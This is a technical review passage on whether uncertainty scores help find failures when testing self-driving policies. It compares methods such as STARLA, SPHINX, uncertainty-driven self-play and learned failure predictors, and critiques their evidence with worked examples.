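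Du and Driggs-Campbell tried something similar, but their reward used the action-value gap, which measures how much a decision matters rather than how uncertain the policy is. Their experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about uncertainty scores. It is older than its 2023 date suggests, since *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) cites it from the proceedings of a 2021 robotics conference.

The tested policy was a network trained to drive fast without collisions on a straight three-lane motorway. The simulation started with 40 vehicles. At each step, tree search chose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car, which allows 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. There is no obvious distance between braking and changing lanes, so the usual penalty for unlikely actions was hard to apply, and Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced it with the gap:

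- for a collision, R = 0
- if time runs out without a collision, R = −∞
- for any other step, R = gap

The gap is never negative, so every further step before the collision can add to the total. The reward therefore favours long drives through many high-gap states that end in a collision just before time runs out. Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the results by how badly the policy drove before each collision, and compared the gap with a simpler reward based on the distance to the car ahead.

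Their yardstick was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance and for responding when the distance becomes too short. For two cars travelling in the same direction, Corso and colleagues give the minimum safe distance as:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂), or zero if this is negative

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during its response time ρ, and must then brake at b₁ or harder. The front car can brake at up to b₂. Corso and colleagues used limits of 0.98 m/s² for a and 6.86 m/s² for both braking values. With these limits, speeds of v₁ = 30 m/s and v₂ = 25 m/s, and a response time of one second, the safe distance is about 55 metres. Their simulated car reacted without delay, so they set the response time to zero, which reduces the distance to 20 metres. A similar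 formula covers sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. The rules then specify how each car must respond, for example how hard it must brake, and any other response is improper.

Du and Driggs-Campbell calculated the share of states in each failure that violated these rules. They describe this share both as unsafe states and as improper responses, which are not quite the same. The gap produced only slightly more violations than the distance reward, and the two distributions peaked in similar places.

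A measure of danger from outside the policy worked better. People labelled states from simulated drives as dangerous or safe, and a Bayesian neural network, whose answer varies a little each time it runs, learned to predict the labels. The reward for an ordinary step became:

R = (1 − σ²) × β × μ + σ² × h

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the predicted probability of danger over several runs, h is the distance reward, and β puts μ and h on a similar scale. When the network's predictions vary more, h gets more weight. But the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so the danger prediction always keeps at least three quarters of the weight. The formula uses the uncertainty of the tester's own model to limit the influence of unreliable predictions.

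From one starting configuration, the median share of unsafe states rose from 21% with the distance reward to 32% with the danger predictor. From another, the distribution of shares also moved upwards. Du and Driggs-Campbell suggest that the distance reward should have matched the safety rules well, which makes the improvement more convincing. They did not report whether either reward led to more collisions for the same number of simulations.

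### An evolutionary search for uncertain episodes

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters them, and carries the best ones over to the next generation. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied this to episodes, which are complete sequences of states and actions. Their method, STARLA, looks for episodes in which the policy earns little reward, a separate model predicts a failure, or the policy has low certainty about its actions. For an episode of n steps:

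certainty = (1/n) × Σ [P(chosen action) − P(next most likely action)]

STARLA averages the action margin over the episode and favours low values. Zolfagharian and colleagues reason that if two actions are nearly tied, a small change to the situation can switch the policy from one to the other, which gives the search a new course of events to explore. This reasoning does not depend on unsure decisions being wrong.

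The mean margin is a questionable measure for finding steps where a tiny change would switch the action. Suppose an episode has 200 steps, with exact ties at five of them and a margin of 0.9 at the rest. Its certainty, which is the mean margin, is 0.88. An episode with a margin of 0.5 at every step has a certainty of 0.5, so the search ranks it above the first, although it has no such steps. Ranking episodes by their smallest margin would find the ties.

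One of the two tested policies balanced a pole on a moving cart and failed if the cart left its track. The other, in a standard exercise called Mountain Car, had to rock an underpowered car back and forth until it reached the top of a hill, and failed if the car went over the edge on the opposite side. Neither policy drove on a road, and the paper uses a self-driving car on a motorway only as an example to explain the method.

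STARLA creates new episodes in two ways. It can alter one state slightly, for example by changing the angle of the pole, and run the policy from there. It can also join the beginning of one episode to the end of another, at a point where the policy's action values are about the same in both. STARLA joins episodes without simulating the result, so it has to run the policy through them afterwards to confirm that they fail. If the policy chooses a different action from the one in the episode, STARLA replaces the policy's observation with the state from the episode and has it choose again. Some of the confirmed failures may therefore depend on a slightly false observation. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the two states are nearly always very similar and real sensors are imperfect too.

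They compared STARLA with random testing for the same number of episodes, once treating the random episodes that start the search as free and once counting them:

| | Episodes run | Failures with STARLA | Failures with random testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cart and pole, starting episodes free** | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 1.32 |
| **Cart and pole, starting episodes counted** | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 1.25 |
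| **Mountain Car, starting episodes free** | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 1.19 |
| **Mountain Car, starting episodes counted** | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 1.11 |

The gains are statistically significant but small, and the policies failed often. Random testing found a failure in about a third of the cart episodes and 13% of the Mountain Car episodes, partly because the standard training rewards did little to discourage these failures. The ratios are weak evidence of how much a search would help with a driving policy that fails once in 100,000 scenarios. Random testing leaves much more room for improvement there, but the search also has far fewer failures to learn from.

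Zolfagharian and colleagues did not run STARLA without the certainty objective, so that objective's contribution is unknown. The model that predicts failures may well have contributed most to finding them, since its precision and recall were 97% for the cart and about 99% for Mountain Car.

### From uncertain moments to new scenarios

SPHINX, which Do and colleagues published in June 2026, uses uncertainty to pick out moments of a drive for closer study. It runs the policy in a simulator and gives each frame a salience score:

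salience = λ₁ × Γ + λ₂ × U + λ₃ × Δ

U is the weighted entropy of the steering, throttle and brake commands. Γ is the share of the policy's visual attention that falls outside the relevant parts of the image, such as lanes and other vehicles, and Δ is how much the controls have changed since the previous frame. The λs are weights. Because the formula adds its terms, a frame can have high salience even if its entropy is zero.

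The rest of the process has five steps:

1. SPHINX selects the frames whose salience exceeds a threshold and merges those that are close together into one event.
2. It finds the frame with the highest salience in each event and cuts out a window of frames around it.
3. A vision-language model examines the window, labels the driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and writes a diagnosis.
4. A language model plans a new scenario that targets the diagnosed weakness, and a program converts the plan into a simulator script.
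5. SPHINX repairs or discards scenarios that the simulator can't run, that are physically impossible, that break traffic rules or that no longer show the weakness. The policy then trains on the remaining ones.

The frames before the salience peak are important because the peak may come after the mistake. In one example, a car approaches on the wrong side of the road. The policy keeps its steering almost straight and the throttle slightly open, then goes from no braking to full braking between two consecutive frames. Δ jumps to about 1 at that point, so salience probably peaks there too. But the mistake was failing to brake earlier, while the controls were steady and Δ was presumably low. Do and colleagues don't give the entropy for these frames, so it's unclear whether the policy was uncertain before it braked.

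They measured how often four policies completed a set of difficult scenarios without an infraction, before and after retraining. For comparison, they also retrained the policies on scenarios from ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, which use language models to create scenarios but don't analyse how the tested policy reaches its decisions. These are the average success rates over five kinds of scenario:

| | DAVE-2 | TransFuser | TCP | RAP-ResNet |
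|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before retraining** | 22.1% | 31.0% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| **After ChatScene** | 41.9% | 49.8% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| **After LLM-Attacker** | 57.5% | 65.3% | 70.1% | 68.2% |
| **After SPHINX** | 85.7% | 88.3% | 93.4% | 92.1% |

The improvement is large, but the test favours the methods that supplied its scenarios. Do and colleagues built the test set by pooling the critical scenarios from all the methods, and they don't describe keeping these out of the training data. A policy retrained with SPHINX may therefore have been trained on some of the test scenarios or on similar ones. If SPHINX supplied more of the scenarios than the other methods did, its advantage was also larger. The test also includes wrong-way drivers as one of its five kinds of scenario, although SPHINX's traffic rules should exclude other cars that drive the wrong way.

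Do and colleagues did not test a version of SPHINX without U, so the experiment can't show how much uncertainty contributed. The attention maps, the changes in the controls or the diagnosis by the vision-language model could each account for much of the gain. The success rates measure how useful the scenarios were for training, not how many simulations SPHINX needs to find a failure or what share of its new scenarios made the original policy fail.

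### Cars rewarded for raising their neighbours' uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, published in October 2026, gives uncertainty a more direct role. Up to 32 simulated cars share each scene, and the same network drives all of them. In every training episode, about half are ordinary cars that receive the usual rewards for driving well. The others are "probing" cars, which also receive a reward for making nearby cars less certain:

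R = (1/3) × Σ [U_j(t) − U_j(t − 1)], summed over the three nearest cars j

U_j(t) is the uncertainty score of car j at time t. The network receives each car's role as an extra input. As the ordinary cars learn to handle a situation, their uncertainty in it should fall, and the probing cars have to find a different situation.

Marvi and colleagues reward a probing car for the change in another car's uncertainty rather than its level. If they rewarded the level, the probing car could drive up to a car that was already uncertain, perhaps because of an unusual junction, and collect reward by staying beside it. To earn reward for the change, it has to be there when the uncertainty rises.

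The formula also limits the total reward for a brief rise in uncertainty. If the same three cars stay nearest, the changes add up to the final uncertainty minus the initial uncertainty. A rise from 0.2 to 1.2 followed by a fall back to 0.2 therefore gives no net reward, apart from a small gain because training gives later rewards slightly less weight. However, a probing car can keep the reward for the rise and avoid the penalty for the fall by moving away before the uncertainty drops. Marvi and colleagues argue that rewarding change is better than rewarding the level, but they did not train a version that rewards the level to compare.

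They did change other parts of the method. The score here is the percentage of trips in the Waymo dataset that reached the goal without a collision:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play** | 99.29 |
| **Ordinary self-play with dropout** | 98.50 |
| **Full method: 3 neighbours, 50% probing cars** | 99.41 |
| **1 neighbour** | 98.97 |
| **5 neighbours** | 99.22 |
| **10 neighbours** | 98.99 |
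| **25% probing cars** | 99.40 |
| **75% probing cars** | 99.04 |
| **No separate roles** | 99.18 |
| **No driving practice before probing starts** | 98.84 |

Dropout alone made the policy worse, and adding the probing cars more than made up for it. The number of neighbours matters, probably because a reward based on one car is too sparse and a reward based on ten includes cars too far away to be affected. The practice period matters too, since a car has to be able to drive before it can get into position to disturb another. The results support using probing cars in training, but they don't show whether uncertainty is the best target for those cars, because none of these versions gave them a different one, such as causing collisions.

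The policy's collision record is also mixed. All the cars drove in the ordinary role in these tests:

| Dataset | Score, ordinary self-play | Score, with probing | Collision rate, ordinary self-play | Collision rate, with probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| **nuPlan** | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| **Argoverse 2** | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

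Only the increase in collisions on Waymo, about 2.6 standard errors, is large compared with the variation between training runs. The differences on the other two datasets are smaller than one standard error. The policy trained with probing cars also left the road more often on Waymo, in 1.13% of trips compared with 0.87%. If no trip failed in both ways, 3.58% of its trips failed overall, compared with 3.03% for ordinary self-play. Marvi and colleagues put more weight on the score, since a timid policy can avoid collisions by never reaching its goal. They attribute the extra collisions to failed attempts to make progress rather than to reckless driving. Still, training against uncertainty did not make the policy safer on the data it was trained for.

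Marvi and colleagues built the method to train policies, not to test them. They did not measure how many failures the probing cars caused per simulation, or compare them with random testing or adaptive stress testing. They found that failures are concentrated among the most uncertain trips, which suggests that such a search could work. But those trips had no probing cars, and a failure rate measured in ordinary traffic may not apply to situations created to raise the score.

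A tester could adapt the idea by freezing the policy and using the rise in its uncertainty as the extra reward in adaptive stress testing. Because the frozen policy would not learn from its mistakes, the search could keep exploiting the same weakness unless the tester also rewarded differences between failures, as Corso and colleagues did. The reward for uncertainty would also have to be small compared with the penalty for ending a run without a failure. Otherwise the search could score highly by repeatedly making the policy uncertain, even if the car responded by stopping safely.

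## Which failures does uncertainty miss, and why?

Even a fairly good uncertainty score misses many failures. When Sima and colleagues used Cluster Entropy on the Hydra-MDP planner, 37.2% of the failures were in moments that a tester relying on the score would skip. By their figures, the planner failed in about 8.3% of the skipped moments, roughly half its overall rate.

Using uncertainty to find failures assumes that where a policy has had little training, its uncertainty score will be high, its decision will be wrong, and the wrong decision will cause a failure. This assumption can be wrong at several steps, and which step is wrong determines whether a better score would help.

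### Training was thin, but every version agrees

Suppose no version of a policy was trained on trams, and all of them treat a tram as a long lorry. They predict that it will brake like a lorry, so they all turn in front of it, with little disagreement.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain why an ensemble cannot detect such an error. For a prediction judged by its squared error:

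expected error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is the aleatoric part of the error. The variance is the scatter of individual networks around the average of all the networks that the same training procedure could have produced, and the bias is the distance between that average and the truth. An ensemble estimates only the variance. If the right speed is 0 and five networks choose 5.9, 5.95, 6, 6.05 and 6.1 metres per second, the variance is 0.005 but the squared bias is 36. Estimating the bias requires the right answer, which can't be determined from the networks' outputs alone.

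The error may instead appear in the model's estimate of noise. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on an artificial curve with a stretch that was hard to learn and had almost no noise. The networks all got that stretch wrong in a similar way, so their disagreement stayed low and the noise they predicted was too high. A tester who ignores the aleatoric part of a score may therefore miss the only sign of a failure. That could be one reason total entropy picked out more mistakes than mutual information in Shao and colleagues' tests on road users. But networks can learn to predict extra noise only where the training data reveal the error, so they can't learn to do this for trams if the data contain none.

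The best recent evidence from driving is discouraging. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained five versions each of UniAD and VAD, two planners that turn camera images into a path. They ran these on recorded drives and measured how far apart the five paths ended after three seconds. They counted a planned path as a failure if it came within a metre of another road user. They also tested dropout on UniAD, with four runs. In the table, average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and random choice would score an average precision equal to the failure rate.

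| Score | AUROC (95% interval) | Average precision | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UniAD, five versions** | 0.60 (0.56–0.64) | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| **VAD, five versions** | 0.63 (0.56–0.69) | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| **UniAD, dropout** | 0.64 (0.59–0.69) | 11.6% | 8.1% |

All three scores beat chance, but not by much. Using ten dropout runs instead of four raised the AUROC only to 0.67. Scores that checked the versions' plans for collisions with detected vehicles did much better, so part of the problem is that the spread of the paths measures how much the versions disagree, not whether their plans are safe. The spread can be large on an empty road because the five versions choose different speeds, and small when they all choose a path that clips a parked van.

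The five versions also shared the original networks for processing camera images, because Xiong and colleagues retrained only the later parts to save computation. If those networks overlook a cyclist, all five versions plan as if the road were clear. For UniAD, the comparison also leaves out 1,369 of 6,019 moments because the planner was tracking no vehicles, so it can't show what happens when tracking fails completely.

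The usual proposal is to vary the versions' designs, training data or sensors. This should reduce the errors they share, but there is little evidence that it exposes more driving failures. Xiong and colleagues retrained more of UniAD than of VAD, and disagreement among the UniAD versions predicted failures no better, although the two planners differ in too many other ways for a fair test. Larger networks may make the problem worse. Jiménez and colleagues cite work in which the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks collapsed as the networks grew.

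Another proposal is to measure how far a scene lies from the training data, which could flag the tram even if every version agreed. The SelfOracle monitor similarly reacts to unfamiliar images, but it caught fewer failures than ensembles in Grewal and colleagues' experiment. Sima and colleagues' results give the proposal more support, though it is tentative. They collected 229 difficult moments in ten categories, such as roundabouts and motorway exits, then compared the images and found that these moments lay at the edges of their test data. Hydra-MDP's average rating ranged from 33 to 72 across the categories, compared with 90 on the full test. However, they started their selection from a list sorted by how well a planner had performed, so low ratings were to be expected. They also measured distance within the test data, not from the training data.

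### Training was plentiful, but it taught the wrong lesson

Suppose that in nearly all the training data, the car ahead pulls away when the traffic light turns green. A policy can learn to go when the car ahead goes, without using the light. If the driver in front runs a red light, the policy follows. Because the training data contains thousands of similar starts, every version of the policy is likely to have learned the same shortcut, and the scene is too similar to that data for a distance measure to flag.

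Wintel and colleagues found 17 moments when their planner, EnDfuser, was highly uncertain for no visible reason as the car was slowing down or about to pull away. They suggest that the planner had linked its behaviour to fixed parts of the scenery, since they tested it in its training towns. Uncertainty was high in these cases, but a cue that always points to the same action would not raise it. EnDfuser's uncertainty also failed to flag some dangerous situations, and they tentatively attribute this failure to sparse or one-sided training data.

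More varied versions of the policy help only if at least one of them has learned a different cue. A tester can learn more by changing only the suspected cue in a simulator, for example by making the car ahead go while the light stays red. But someone has to suspect the cue first, and the uncertainty score doesn't help identify it.

A policy can also break a rule with complete certainty because nothing in its training penalised it. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* states that its policy does not necessarily keep to its lane or respect right of way, since the reward includes neither. Suppose the policy turns left in front of a car that has priority, and the other driver avoids a collision by braking hard. The policy still reaches its goal, so the turn earns the full reward. More training only makes the value estimates agree more closely on a high value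 for the turn.

Developers can add the missing rule to the training. Ryu and colleagues did this by penalising the planner for leaving the centre of the lane when the human driver had stayed in it. On a set of difficult scenes, the lane-keeping score rose from 95.0 to 95.9 and the overall score from 66.6 to 67.8, though one measure of comfort fell from 81.8 to 77.8. The penalty was partly meant to stop the planner from leaving its lane to avoid areas where its map was uncertain, so a planner that acts on its own uncertainty can create new violations. Adding one rule also doesn't fix others that are still missing. The policy's own signals don't help with this, so a tester has to check the rules separately, including in runs with low uncertainty scores.

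### The hazard is missing from the input

When a motorcycle is hidden behind an oncoming van, the policy receives the same input as it would if the road behind the van were empty, so any uncertainty score computed from that input is also the same.

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* studied a related problem on a simulated motorway. Five networks predicted the next observation of the car and its four nearest neighbours, and their disagreement set how much guidance the driving policy received from a teacher that could see everything. At the hardest level, each neighbour had a 50% chance of disappearing from the observation at every step. The simulator replaced a missing vehicle's data with zeros in both the networks' input and the observation they had to predict. The networks could therefore all be correct about a missing vehicle by predicting zeros, so its absence gave no reason for their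 predictions to differ.

The guidance fell to its minimum within about the first 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. A similar policy with constant, weak guidance collided in 17.8% of episodes when neighbours disappeared 10% of the time and in 26.7% when they disappeared half the time. A simple schedule that reduced the guidance steadily, without using disagreement, had a higher average return than the ensemble at the hardest level (116.5 compared with 89.2, over three runs each).

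The mechanism is convincing, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it caused the drop in guidance. Guidance fell even faster when few vehicles were missing. The reference level for disagreement came from the first 800 steps, when the networks had barely trained, so disagreement would probably have dropped below it anyway. The vehicles also disappeared at random from one step to the next, and the networks took three recent observations as input, so even at the hardest level a vehicle was absent from all three only 12.5% of the time. A real van can hide a motorcycle for several seconds. Finally, these networks predicted observations, not driving decisions.

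The paper proposes training the networks to predict the full scene, including the missing vehicles, but does not test this, and it may not be enough. Networks trained to minimise squared error learn the average of what might be behind the van. With enough data they would all learn the same average, so they would agree again even though the danger was still there. The uncertainty about the motorcycle is aleatoric for the policy, so each network would need to predict a range of possibilities.

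A policy can learn that a blocked view is risky in general. In Ryu and colleagues' planner, for example, blocked views raise the uncertainty of the map. That uncertainty may lead a tester to junctions with parked vans, but it can't show whether there is a motorcycle behind a particular van. Only the simulator has that information, so the tester has to place the motorcycle there.

### The decision was sound, but another part went wrong

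A planner can choose a sensible path for the road its map shows while the map itself is wrong. Ryu and colleagues show examples in which a planner left the road because its map rated the area beyond the edge as drivable with high confidence. They address this by giving each patch of the map a safety score:

S = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H

Here p is the probability that the patch is drivable, and H is the entropy of that yes-or-no prediction, scaled to a maximum of 1. A patch with p = 0.5 has H = 1 and a score of 0.5. The planner favors paths whose lowest score is high.

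This improved results on the difficult scenes, but most of the gain came from the map rather than its uncertainty. The overall score rose from 59.7 to 66.6 when the planner used a detailed map of the road surface, and to 69.2 when it also used the map's uncertainty. The formula also can't correct a confident mistake. If the map wrongly gives a pavement a 99% chance of being drivable, the uncertainty H is only 0.08 and the safety score is 0.95.

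Errors can also arise after the decision. Suppose a planner decides to stop 3 metres before a crossing, but slow software delays the brakes by 0.3 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the car travels an extra 4.5 metres and stops 1.5 metres past the edge of the crossing. Every version of the planner may agree on the plan, and the plan would be correct. Testers can't detect worn brakes or a slow computer from a score computed from the planner, so they have to vary these conditions directly, as Warner and colleagues did with position errors in their truck tests.

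### The score is high, but the car drives safely

Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless. A policy may never have encountered a street decorated for a festival, but it only has to keep driving straight. A survey of safety monitors that Xiong and colleagues cite notes that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. Measures of distance from the training data therefore catch some confident failures but also flag harmless scenes like this one.

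A policy's uncertainty can also be high where its decisions are sound, because several manoeuvres are equally good or other drivers' intentions are unclear. Wintel and colleagues found high variance mainly at junctions and bends, where such situations are common.

Missing route information can also add noise to an uncertainty score. EnDfuser receives only the next point on its route, and the points are about 30 metres apart. When a planned path extends past that point, the planner has no route information for the rest, and its sampled paths spread out sideways. Wintel and colleagues' score excludes this spread because it uses only the first second of each path. A tester who measured the spread of the whole path would flag many of these moments, even though the spread is little evidence of a safety problem.

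These false leads are a bigger problem for a search that maximises the score than for a simple ranking. Suppose streets with confusing old road markings score 0.9 and never lead to a failure, while left turns in front of trams score 0.6 and fail once in 50 runs. A search that follows the score will use all of its 1,000 runs on road markings and find no failures. Splitting the runs equally between the two would find about ten. The search can also raise the score by adding more confusing markings, which makes the policy less certain without putting the car in danger. If the search controls the sensor errors, as it did in Koren and colleagues' pedestrian tests, it may raise the score just by scrambling the measurements.

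A tester can keep the reward for uncertainty small and can also stop testing a group of scenarios after a set number of safe runs. After 150 safe runs in a row, the failure rate in a group is probably below 2%. Marvi and colleagues reward a rise in uncertainty instead of its level, but the search can still make the policy uncertain without making it fail. Using only the epistemic part of the score would exclude uncertainty about which of several equally good manoeuvres to choose, provided that the tester can separate that part from the rest.

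### The score peaks too late

Suppose a car pulls out to overtake and hits a stationary vehicle in the other lane four seconds later. The mistake was pulling out, but the uncertainty score may peak only just before the impact, when the car is in a situation that good drivers rarely reach. A tester who studies the peak will see the car braking as hard as it can and learn little about why it pulled out. A search that alters the scenario around the peak will also change it too late to affect that decision.

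Frames recorded after a failure are even worse, because a crash can itself raise the uncertainty score. For example, Wintel and colleagues' training data contain no collisions or other infractions, so the moments after one are always unfamiliar.

The remedy is to use only scores from before the crash became unavoidable. Warner and colleagues' braking test for unavoidable crashes, which had a limit of 7 m/s², can supply the cut-off. For a vehicle approaching another one directly ahead that keeps a constant speed:

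required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × distance)

At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the required braking is 2.5 m/s² at 45 metres and reaches the braking limit at about 16 metres, roughly one second before impact. The tester would discard every score after that point. This cut-off is approximate because the car might still be able to steer around the obstacle. The cut-off can also come well after the decision to overtake.

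Earlier scores contain less information, though they were still useful in Grewal and colleagues' experiment. If the score was never high before the crash became unavoidable, the crash is a confident failure, and checking earlier scores does not help.

### The same score means something else in new conditions

Marvi and colleagues checked their curve for turning scores into failure probabilities only on Waymo scenes, where the policy's collision rate was 2.3%. They did not check it on the nuPlan dataset, where the rate was 9.5%. If the nuPlan scores were distributed like the Waymo scores, the curve would predict failures in about 3.6% of trips, well under half the true rate. There is no reason to expect the policy's uncertainty to reflect collisions caused by replayed cars that did not react, so a score can lose its calibration even when the road looks familiar.

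The uncertainty score may also fail to rise when it should. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which networks gave the same aleatoric estimate for every input outside their training conditions. If a driving policy had this fault, its aleatoric estimate would stay at an ordinary level in a snowstorm, even if it had never been trained on snow.

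A tester can use test results from the new conditions to refit the curve that converts uncertainty scores to failure probabilities. This corrects the probabilities but leaves the order of the scenarios unchanged, since a higher score still means a higher probability. If the score no longer separates safe drives from failures in snow, the refitted curve will be nearly flat, so it will give the right average failure rate but won't help the tester choose which scenarios to test.

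### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The formulas for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may largely measure the same thing. *Position* reports that the two were almost perfectly correlated in an ensemble trained to classify photographs. It also reports that the aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic ones, and that the epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as the aleatoric ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark on small photographs with rank correlations of at least 0.88 across a range of methods. Using a separate method for each kind of uncertainty may not solve the problem, since *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) did this and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its models.

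*Not Just How Much, But Where* points out that a high correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't prove that the separation failed, because they may really occur together. Junctions in heavy rain at night, for example, are both rare in the training data and hard to read. But in the same paper, the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network and only 0.312 for one trained from scratch, and the data alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. This is a concern for driving because many recent policies start from pretrained networks.

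*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof that no calculation on a model's predicted probabilities alone can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. So if a driving policy gives waiting and going equal probability, we can't tell from those probabilities alone whether training data were missing.

The paper's remedy is to train a separate output for each kind of uncertainty. In one series of runs, which left out one of the method's training terms, the correlation between the two outputs fell to about 0.2. However, the epistemic output's correlation with the model's actual errors was below 0.03, so it was almost useless for finding mistakes. *HybridFlow* (2025), another model designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, generally had lower correlations between them than its rivals on three datasets. Neither result concerns driving,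 and low correlation is a poor goal in itself because a random number would also achieve it.

Evidential outputs do not avoid the problem, as several analyses that Jiménez and colleagues cite confirm.

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) offers a more principled solution, which is to train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same input. For driving, this would mean recording two drivers in the same situation. The model predicts what the first driver will do, then is shown what that driver did and predicts what the second will do. If it has learned from thousands of junctions that half of drivers wait, seeing that the first one waited should not change its prediction for the second. If it has not learned whether drivers wait for trams, seeing what the first driver did should change that prediction a lot. The size of the change measures the model's epistemic uncertainty.

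Recorded drives contain only one driver's action for each moment, and the paper shows that a model trained on them can estimate only total uncertainty unless the developer makes further assumptions about the data. In a simulator, a developer can put several people in the same situation and record what each one does. This takes far more effort than computing an uncertainty score and requires new training, so a tester who receives a finished policy can't do it.

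## What other signals can guide the search, and how do they compare?

An uncertainty score cannot lead a tester to failures where the policy is confident. Other signals can, because they come from test outcomes, earlier failures, human takeovers, a copy of the planner or the tester's own statistics. Each has its own requirements, such as a full simulation of every candidate scenario or a record of past failures.

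### How close the car came to a collision

The simplest signals describe the outcome of a run, such as the smallest distance to another road user. The simulator supplies them, so the tester needs no access to the policy. The search keeps the scenarios with the smallest distances and varies them. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) used a genetic search to test the driving software Baidu Apollo, with the distance between the car and a pedestrian as one of the objectives. Its search caused twice as many collisions as random testing with the same number of tests.

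Outcome signals become weak when failures are rare. If the tester records only whether the car crashed, thousands of safe runs look identical, which gives the search no basis for choosing which ones to vary. Distance to other objects helps only if it shrinks gradually as the search approaches a failure. Suppose a policy keeps 2 metres from everything it recognises, but fails to recognise empty car trailers and drives into them. A thousand runs with a gap of 2 metres give no hint of that failure. Small distances can also be normal. A search that follows distance could use all its runs on a street where the car routinely passes parked vans at half a metre.

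How quickly a search finds its first collision is also a poor guide to how well the rest of the search will go. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared its search with Legend, a rival method that starts from accident reports. Legend found its first collision in 11 steps, while the newer method took 20. Over 1,600 steps, however, the newer method averaged one collision every 9 steps and found 13 types of collision, while Legend averaged one every 15 steps and found 11 types.

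In a student project, *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Moss (2021) strengthened the outcome signal by combining distance with closing speed. Adaptive stress testing controlled the position errors of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Moss trained simple classifiers on 1,000 earlier runs, three of which had ended in a collision, and added their output to the search reward. The share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 0.4% to between 11% and 15%, but the standard deviation across repeats was about as large as the average. The car followed fixed rules instead of a learned policy, and the figures don't separate collisions by kind.

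### Learning from the failures of weaker versions

A learned failure predictor estimates how likely a scenario is to cause a failure before anyone runs it. Most predictors learn from recorded failures, but a good policy rarely fails. At the failure rate of the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested in 2018, collecting 100 falls would have taken about 11 million episodes. Du and Driggs-Campbell's danger classifier learned from human labels instead.

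They solved this by using earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, which failed often during training. For each training episode, they recorded the starting situation x, whether the policy failed, and a description θ of the version, such as how long it had trained and how much random exploration it was using. They then trained a network to predict the probability of failure, f(x, θ).

The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in similar situations. In the ideal case, the probability splits into two factors:

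f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g is the difficulty of the situation and h is the weakness of the version. A version that fails 1,000 times as often provides 1,000 times as many failures to learn g from. The network may estimate h badly for the final version, but that error doesn't change the ranking of situations, and a search only needs the ranking.

The search draws a batch of situations at random, runs the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats with a new batch until the policy fails. If the predictor were perfect, running its highest-rated situation repeatedly would be fastest. But an imperfect predictor could rate a harmless situation highest, and the search would then keep running that situation without finding a failure.

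Uesato and colleagues tested policies that drove a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Only the shape of the track varied, and a failure was any collision with a wall. Across five policies, the predictor reduced the expected number of episodes before a failure by a median factor of 198, with a range of 65 to 250. Finding a failure took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, and the search was still 27 times faster after including the five minutes needed to train the predictor. For the humanoid, the median reduction in episodes was 3,100-fold.

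They also tried rerunning the situations where the policy had failed during training. For the driving policy, fewer than 20 of these could occur in the test, and none of them caused a failure.

### Estimating how often the policy fails

A search that seeks out failures finds far more of them than ordinary driving would, so its raw failure rate is misleading. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this with importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of a situation in ordinary driving, the tester chooses situations with a different probability q(x) and gives each failure a weight:

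q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x)

weight of a failure = p(x) / q(x)

Suppose two situations are equally common, but the predictor gives one a failure probability 100 times higher. The tester runs that one ten times as often, because ten is the square root of 100, and counts each failure in it a tenth as much. Using the square root minimises the variance of the estimate, which depends on the sum of p² × f / q over all situations. Here p is the probability that a situation occurs, f is its predicted probability of failure, and q is the probability that the tester runs it. The sum is smallest when q is proportional to p × √f.

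This method needed 750 driving runs to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, whereas random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000.

The weights make the estimate correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as it never gives zero probability to a situation that can cause a failure. A very low probability can still make most estimates too low. For example, if the predictor gives tram scenarios a tiny probability of failure but the policy does fail in front of trams, the tester will hardly ever run those scenarios. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests as well, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

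### What later work found about these predictors

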